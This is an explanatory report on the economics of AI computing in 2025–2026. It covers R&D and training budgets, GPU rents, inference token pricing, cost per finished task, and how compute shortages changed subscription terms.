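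Before the final training run, which produces the released model, a developer tests ideas on smaller models, generates training data and trains some models it never releases. Denain and Wu compared spending on final runs with all spending on computing for research and development (R&D).

| Company | R&D computing | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
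| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

Z.ai and MiniMax are Chinese developers that had to publish their accounts before selling shares. OpenAI's figure is less reliable because it comes from press reports of investor documents, and because Epoch AI had to assume that the company spreads its research computing over two years.

At these shares, a developer whose final run costs $2.1 billion would spend $9–22 billion on R&D computing. Cottier and colleagues assumed that developing a model takes just 1.2 to 4 times as much computation as its final run. They counted only the work that led to one model, while Denain and Wu counted everything the company tried. Experiments also use GPUs less efficiently, so they account for a larger share of the spending than of the FLOP.

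Staff costs don't depend on GPU rents, so they reduce the effect of price changes on the total cost. For four models from 2020 to 2023, Cottier and colleagues found that pay for researchers and engineers, including company shares, made up 29–49% of development costs. Doubling the price of computing would therefore have raised the total by 51–71%. Using reported company projections, Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion in 2025, including $4.1 billion on R&D computing and $2.7 billion on running its models for customers. That leaves $2.9 billion, or 30%, for staff and everything else.

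### When would budgets slow the growth of training?

If the price of computing stays flat or rises, budgets could slow the growth of training as early as 2027. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that this spending is growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI. The table shows how fast training could grow if its share of spending stayed the same.

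| Price trend | Growth in spending needed for fivefold growth in training | Growth in training if spending grows fourfold | Growth in training if spending grows threefold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49% more per dollar each year | 3.4-fold | 6.0-fold | 4.5-fold |
| Doubling every 2.5 years | 3.8-fold | 5.3-fold | 4.0-fold |
| Flat | 5-fold | 4-fold | 3-fold |
| Cost rises 20% a year | 6-fold | 3.3-fold | 2.5-fold |

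Revenue could support this growth in spending for now. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue tripled in a year to more than $40 billion. Anthropic's revenue grew 45% in the third quarter, to $16.8 billion, and Mowshowitz notes that the company had $131 billion on hand.

A $10 billion final training run looks affordable by 2028. Anthropic spent 60% of its computing budget on R&D in 2025. If that share still holds and 10–23% of R&D spending goes to final runs, its current budget of about $40 billion a year provides $2.4–5.5 billion for them. A $10 billion run would need an annual budget of $72–167 billion, which Anthropic would reach within about a year if its spending kept growing fourfold a year.

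A $100 billion run would need ten times as much, or $720 billion to $1.7 trillion a year. In 2026, all the companies building AI data centres were investing a combined total of close to $1 trillion a year. Even a developer that put half its R&D computing into one run would need a budget of about $330 billion. The cloud companies that would have to build the capacity are also running short of their own cash. In June 2026, Epoch AI expected the combined investment of five of them to overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter.

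Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives three scenarios for the hardware cost of the largest training cluster in 2030: $30 billion if AI disappoints, $200 billion if past trends continue, and $1 trillion if investors expect AI to automate much of the economy. At current H100 prices and rents, renting a $200 billion cluster for nine months would cost about $96 billion. In that middle scenario, investment growth slows to 20% a year after 2030 because power and chips run short. A budget limit near $100 billion would then take effect around 2029 or 2030, while in the low scenario the limit would be about $14 billion and would probably take effect in 2028.

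Once spending on the largest training run stops growing, the price trend determines how fast the computation used in that run grows. Suppose spending is capped at $100 billion. At the end of 2032, that would buy a run of 5 × 10^29 FLOP if computation per dollar had grown 49% a year, but only 5 × 10^28 FLOP if prices had stayed flat. If prices had risen 20% a year, it would buy 1.6 × 10^28 FLOP, and the largest affordable run would be shrinking every year.

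## Why can AI use get cheaper while GPU rents rise?

Most people who use AI pay for inference, which means running a trained model to do work such as answering questions or writing code. Sellers usually charge for it by the token. One index of token prices fell 69% between late May and late November 2026, in a year when GPU rents rose by more than half. Token prices could fall while rents rose because each GPU produced more tokens per hour and customers moved to cheaper models. But cheaper tokens don't always mean smaller bills, because newer ways of using AI need many more tokens.

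### The cost of a token

For a company that rents its GPUs,

cost per million tokens = rent per GPU-hour ÷ tokens produced per GPU-hour × 1,000,000

Suppose a GPU rents for $2 an hour and produces 1,000 tokens a second, or 3.6 million an hour. A million tokens then cost $0.56. If the rent rises 50% to $3 and output triples to 10.8 million tokens an hour, a million tokens cost $0.28, half as much as before.

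The speed of a GPU's memory usually limits its output. To generate each token, the GPU has to read the model's parameters (the numbers set by training) and the stored data for the conversation so far, but it does little arithmetic with each number it reads.

A hypothetical model with 40 billion parameters, stored as 8-bit numbers, fills 40 gigabytes. If each conversation takes another 0.5 gigabytes, an H100, which reads about 3,350 gigabytes a second, can write 83 tokens a second for a single user. With batching, the GPU serves many users at once. If it serves 80, it reads the parameters once for all of them and writes 3,350 tokens a second in total. Each token is then about 40 times cheaper, but each user's answer arrives at half the speed.

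The table applies the same calculation to two chips, using Silicon Data's rents for late November 2026. In each row with more than one user, conversations fill all the memory that the model leaves free.

| Chip and number format | Users at once | Tokens per second | Dollars per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 8-bit | 1 | 83 | 10.34 |
| H100, 8-bit | 80 | 3,350 | 0.26 |
| B200, 8-bit | 304 | 12,700 | 0.16 |
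| B200, 4-bit | 688 | 28,700 | 0.07 |

These are upper limits calculated from Nvidia's memory specifications, and real systems are slower. The largest models also don't fit on one GPU, so providers spread them over many linked GPUs.

The B200 has 2.4 times as much memory as the H100, but the model takes up 40 gigabytes on both, so the B200 has 3.8 times as much room left for conversations. It therefore produces 3.8 times as many tokens for 2.3 times the rent, even though the two chips cost about the same per FLOP. Arithmetic speed alone is a poor guide to inference costs. A November 2026 index listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* compares chips for inference by memory and the links between chips as well as by FLOP/s.

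A provider that ran this model on H100s in the 8-bit format paid $0.16 per million tokens in November 2025. A year later, it would have paid 57% more per token with the same setup, but 57% less if it had moved to B200s and the 4-bit format, despite the higher rents.

Providers have other ways to get more from a GPU:

- **Smaller models** leave more memory for conversations. Halving the model in the example to 20 billion parameters would raise the H100's output by 50%.
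- **Sparse models** use only some of their parameters for each token. This saves arithmetic, which matters most when a model reads a long prompt, but the whole model still has to fit in memory.
- **Caching** stores the results of processing text so that the GPU doesn't have to process it again. An agent usually resends its whole history at every step. If it takes 50 steps and each adds 2,000 tokens, the model receives 2.55 million tokens in total, but only 100,000 of them are new.

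All of this helps only if the GPU is busy. *Is AI Computing Power Becoming a Commodity?* (Belt and Thomas, 2026) cites an estimate that some companies use as little as 5% of their GPU clusters' capacity. At 5%, a million tokens on the H100 would cost $5.11 instead of $0.26, so a company with little work for its GPUs is better off buying tokens from a provider with many customers.

### How did token prices and rents move apart in 2026?

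Silicon Data's *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)* tracks the average price of a million tokens across more than 300 models, weighted by usage. *The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026) reports that the index peaked at $2.07 in late May and fell below $1 in October. By 21 November it was $0.65. Ramp's average of what businesses pay OpenAI and Anthropic fell 48% between late February and October, from a peak of $1.22.

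Phillips (2026) compared both companies' figures with GPU rents in a later Axios article, *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, and concluded that AI companies' costs were rising while their prices fell, which made sustained profits unlikely any time soon. But rent is a cost per hour and the token price is revenue per token, so comparing them requires the number of tokens per GPU-hour, which neither series includes. If rents had been flat since May, output per GPU would have had to rise 3.2-fold by late November for token revenue to cover the same share of the rent. With rising rents, it would have had to rise more. Much of that increase could come from customers switching to small models, so we can't tell from the two price trends alone whether margins shrank.

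Figures for November show how GPU rents can rise while tokens get cheaper. According to EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026), paid token use rose 79% from October, the volume-weighted average price fell 39%, and spending rose 8%. In the same month, neocloud rents rose 6.7% for the H100 and 10.9% for the B200. If output per GPU had risen 64%, just enough to offset the lower price, the extra tokens would still have required 9% more GPU-hours.

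Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after a nineteenth-century economist who noticed that more efficient steam engines increased coal use. But EconoTimes names no source for its figures, and some of the extra use would have come without a price cut. The paradox also doesn't always hold. Ramp's customers used more tokens in August and September while their total spending stayed flat. If output per GPU rose as fast as prices fell, they needed no more GPU-hours than before.

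### Price cuts or cheaper models?

The average token price can fall without any seller cutting prices. Silicon Data says its index also moves when customers switch models and when the balance between input and output tokens changes. If new tokens cost $1 per million and cached ones $0.10, the agent in the 50-step example costs about $0.35 for 2.55 million tokens, or $0.14 per million. A customer who moves from short chats to agents pays 86% less per token at unchanged prices. Chris Clark of the model marketplace OpenRouter told Phillips that cached tokens from long agent sessions were contributing to the fall.

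Ramp's figures suggest that switching from frontier models, the most capable ones on sale, to cheaper ones explains only part of the fall in prices. *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that frontier models fell from 53% of use in early August to 45% in September. That shift would have lowered the average price by roughly 15% at most, even if the cheaper models had been free. Over about the same weeks, the average price that businesses paid fell 38% at OpenAI and 22% at Anthropic. Price cuts, caching and switching among the cheaper models must account for the rest. OpenAI, for example, cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%.

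Steve Hou of Silicon Data puts more weight on customers moving to open-weight models. That could be right for Silicon Data's index, which covers those models, but the shift can't explain a fall in what businesses pay OpenAI and Anthropic. Only 3.6% of the businesses on Ramp's platform used open or Chinese models.

Chinese developers cut prices on existing models too. Global Times' *Global AI token prices plunge as technology improves* (2026) reports cuts of 75% for DeepSeek's V4-Pro in May and 50% for MiniMax-M3 on Tencent's cloud in June, after price rises earlier in the year.

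Over a longer period, such cuts were unusual. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) tracked every model version sold on OpenRouter from February 2024 to October 2026.

| Measure on OpenRouter | Change per year |
|---|---|
| Price of the same version, all versions counted equally | −14% |
| Price of the same version, weighted by tokens | +11% |
| Average price paid | −17% |
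| Price at constant quality | −71% |

The second row is positive because the makers of two popular models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash, raised their low introductory prices once customers had adopted them. The last row adjusts prices for each model's capability, speed and other features. This adjusted price fell much faster than the others because new models offered more for the same money. Customers who kept using the same model mostly missed that improvement.

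### A token, a capability and a finished task

Customers want a piece of work done, and the price of a token is only loosely related to the cost of that work. An alternative is to measure the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), written for Epoch AI, does this with five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, looking for the cheapest way to reach each score at each date. Since 2023, the lowest cost of reaching a given score has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year.

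*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports that the cost of scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, fell from $0.30 a question with OpenAI's o3 in early 2025 to $0.0004 with GPT-5.6 Luna less than 18 months later. The cost of reaching a given score falls fastest when that score is new, by 66% a quarter at first and 32% a quarter two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new capability before rivals catch up.

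Other estimates vary widely. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and score. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, a company blog post from August 2026, estimates that a given capability costs about a thirtieth of what it did a year earlier.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) reports a much slower fall of about 40% a year in the list price per token at constant quality between January 2025 and July 2026, with a 95% interval of 10% to 59%. Zhu estimated this by matching 21,024 posted prices with benchmark scores. The estimates differ mostly because Roodman tracks the cheapest way to reach a given score, including any savings from using fewer tokens, while Zhu tracks list prices across the whole market, including those of expensive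 models. Zhang and colleagues' estimate of 71% lies between the two, probably in part because they give more weight to the models customers use. When Zhu weighted a small group of models by use, the fall in their prices was also steeper.

Benchmarks can also overstate a model's quality if its training data included the test questions, which can make a cheap model seem better value than it is. Zhu found signs consistent with this in six of the nine benchmarks that could be tested. Without those six, the estimated fall in price slowed to about 30% a year.

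The cost of a finished task depends on how many tokens an attempt uses and how often it works. If a customer repeats the task until it succeeds,

cost of a finished task = tokens per attempt × price per token ÷ share of attempts that succeed

Reasoning models write long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, and agents call a model many times. The next table shows one hypothetical programming task as a company moves from a chatbot to an agent while tokens get cheaper. The last column also includes $5 of a person's time to check each attempt.

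| Method | Tokens per attempt | Price per million tokens | Success rate | Computing cost per finished task | Cost including checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 2,000 | $10 | 20% | $0.10 | $25.10 |
| Reasoning model | 30,000 | $4 | 40% | $0.30 | $12.80 |
| Agent | 2,550,000 | $0.50 | 80% | $1.59 | $7.84 |

Although the token price falls 95%, the computing cost of the task rises 16-fold. The company still saves money because its staff check fewer failures. This is one reason AI budgets can grow while token prices fall. Ramp's most AI-intensive 1% of firms spent about $7,200 per employee per month. At the average price of $0.68 per million tokens that Roytburg reported in September, that would buy each employee more than 10 billion tokens a month.

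Epoch AI has argued that the high cost of reasoning may not last, because the cost of any given capability falls so fast. If it falls 13-fold a year, the agent's $1.59 would become $0.12 a year later, provided the customer keeps doing the same task. Many customers will use the savings to attempt something harder, so their bills may not fall.

It is unclear whether real tasks have become cheaper. Some of Zhu's estimates of the price per completed task at constant quality show a rise, and others show a fall. The token counts came from a single measurement in summer 2026, and the data covered only 14 of the 87 models that Roodman found to be cheapest for some score. These estimates neither confirm nor contradict Roodman's 13-fold figure, which is for exam questions and games. The price of tasks that take an agent several hours could change differently.

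### How long can efficiency offset rising rents?

The GPU cost per token falls as long as the number of tokens per GPU-hour grows faster than the rent. The table gives a rough test of this, based on measured price falls. The test assumes that prices would keep falling at the measured rates if rents were flat, and that providers would pass on any rent increase in full.

| What the customer buys | Fall in price per year | Rent increase in one year that would cancel it |
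|---|---|---|
| Cheapest way to reach a score, average (Roodman) | 92% | 13-fold |
| The same, two years after a model first reached it | 79% | 4.7-fold |
| Constant quality, OpenRouter (Zhang and colleagues) | 71% | 3.4-fold |
| Constant quality, list prices (Zhu) | 40% | 1.7-fold |
| Average price paid, OpenRouter (Zhang and colleagues) | 17% | 1.2-fold |

Rents rose 57% in the year to November 2026. Customers who always switch to the cheapest adequate model would hardly notice another increase of that size. But on Zhu's measure, it would cancel nearly all of a year's progress, leaving prices only 6% lower than a year earlier.

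Something like that may have happened in the first half of 2026. All of the fall in Zhu's index came in 2025, and the index then rose by about 5% from January to July 2026, while rents were climbing. But the interval around that estimate runs from a 17% fall to a 32% rise. The index also falls in steps when cheap new models arrive, and two months in 2025 account for half of its total fall. A few months without such a release would therefore look the same as the effect of higher rents.

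The test has errors in both directions. GPU rents fell for much of the period before late 2025, so part of the measured price fall came from cheaper computing and can't be expected to continue when rents rise. But a token's price also includes the seller's profit and other costs, so a 57% rise in rents needn't raise that price by 57%.

Some of the savings also have a limit. A provider can't fill the same memory twice, gains nothing more from caching once all repeated text is cached, and can halve the bits used to store each number only a couple more times. Suppose output per GPU grows 3-fold in the first year, 2-fold in the second and 1.5-fold in the third, while rents rise 57% every year. The cost of a token falls to 52% of its starting level, then to 41%, and then rises to 43%. New ways to make models smaller could postpone that rise for years, as they have so far.

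Price cuts that come out of profits will run out sooner. An industry insider told Global Times that DeepSeek was charging little more than the cost of electricity. Electricity is only about 8% of the cost of an H100-hour in the earlier model, so if the insider was right, DeepSeek was recovering almost none of the cost of its chips. Such a price makes sense for a company that has idle GPUs or is trying to gain market share, but not permanently.

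### How did the shortage reach users?

Customers with flat subscriptions first noticed the shortage as worse service. Belt and Thomas, consultants at BCG, describe how AI companies used to handle surges in demand with rate limits, queues and slower responses while charging the same monthly fee. In March and April 2026, as H100 contract rents were jumping, several companies changed their terms:

- Windsurf, a coding tool, replaced flat credits with hard weekly limits in March.
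- OpenAI began charging for Codex, its coding agent, by the token in early April.
- GitHub tightened the limits on its coding assistant, Copilot, a few days later.
- Anthropic began moving business customers to a fee of $20 per user plus its normal token prices in April. According to Belt and Thomas, it explicitly linked the change to the shortage of computing.

Token price indexes largely miss such changes. If a $200 subscription allows 400 million tokens a month and the company halves the limit, the price doubles for the heaviest users, from $0.50 to $1 per million, though no listed price has changed. Metering can raise the price of heavy use and lower the price of light use. Suppose an employer had paid a flat $100 a month for each employee. Under the new terms, at the average of $0.90 per million tokens that Ramp's customers paid Anthropic in September, it would pay $290 for an employee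 who uses 300 million tokens a month and $38 for one who uses 20 million.

Charging by the token also gives sellers a reason to generate too much, often in the form of reasoning that users pay for but can't see. Feng and Stiller tested models on 106 programming tasks and found that, as they allowed more attempts per task, metered bills grew faster than the cost of running the model in every configuration they could compare. Sellers that charge a fixed price instead have a reason to stop too early.

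Businesses responded by economising. Roytburg reports that Amazon and Meta dropped internal rankings of the employees who used the most AI, Microsoft cancelled subscriptions to Claude Code, and other companies made cheaper models the default. Ramp's top 1% of spenders cut their spending per employee by nearly 10% in August.

Belt and Thomas expect token prices to start varying with the time of day, as wholesale electricity prices do. GPUs rented on long contracts cost the same at night as in the morning, so a provider with spare capacity at 3 a.m. gains by selling tokens at any price that more than covers the extra electricity. A company could save money by running less urgent jobs overnight, and the same GPUs would produce more tokens per day.
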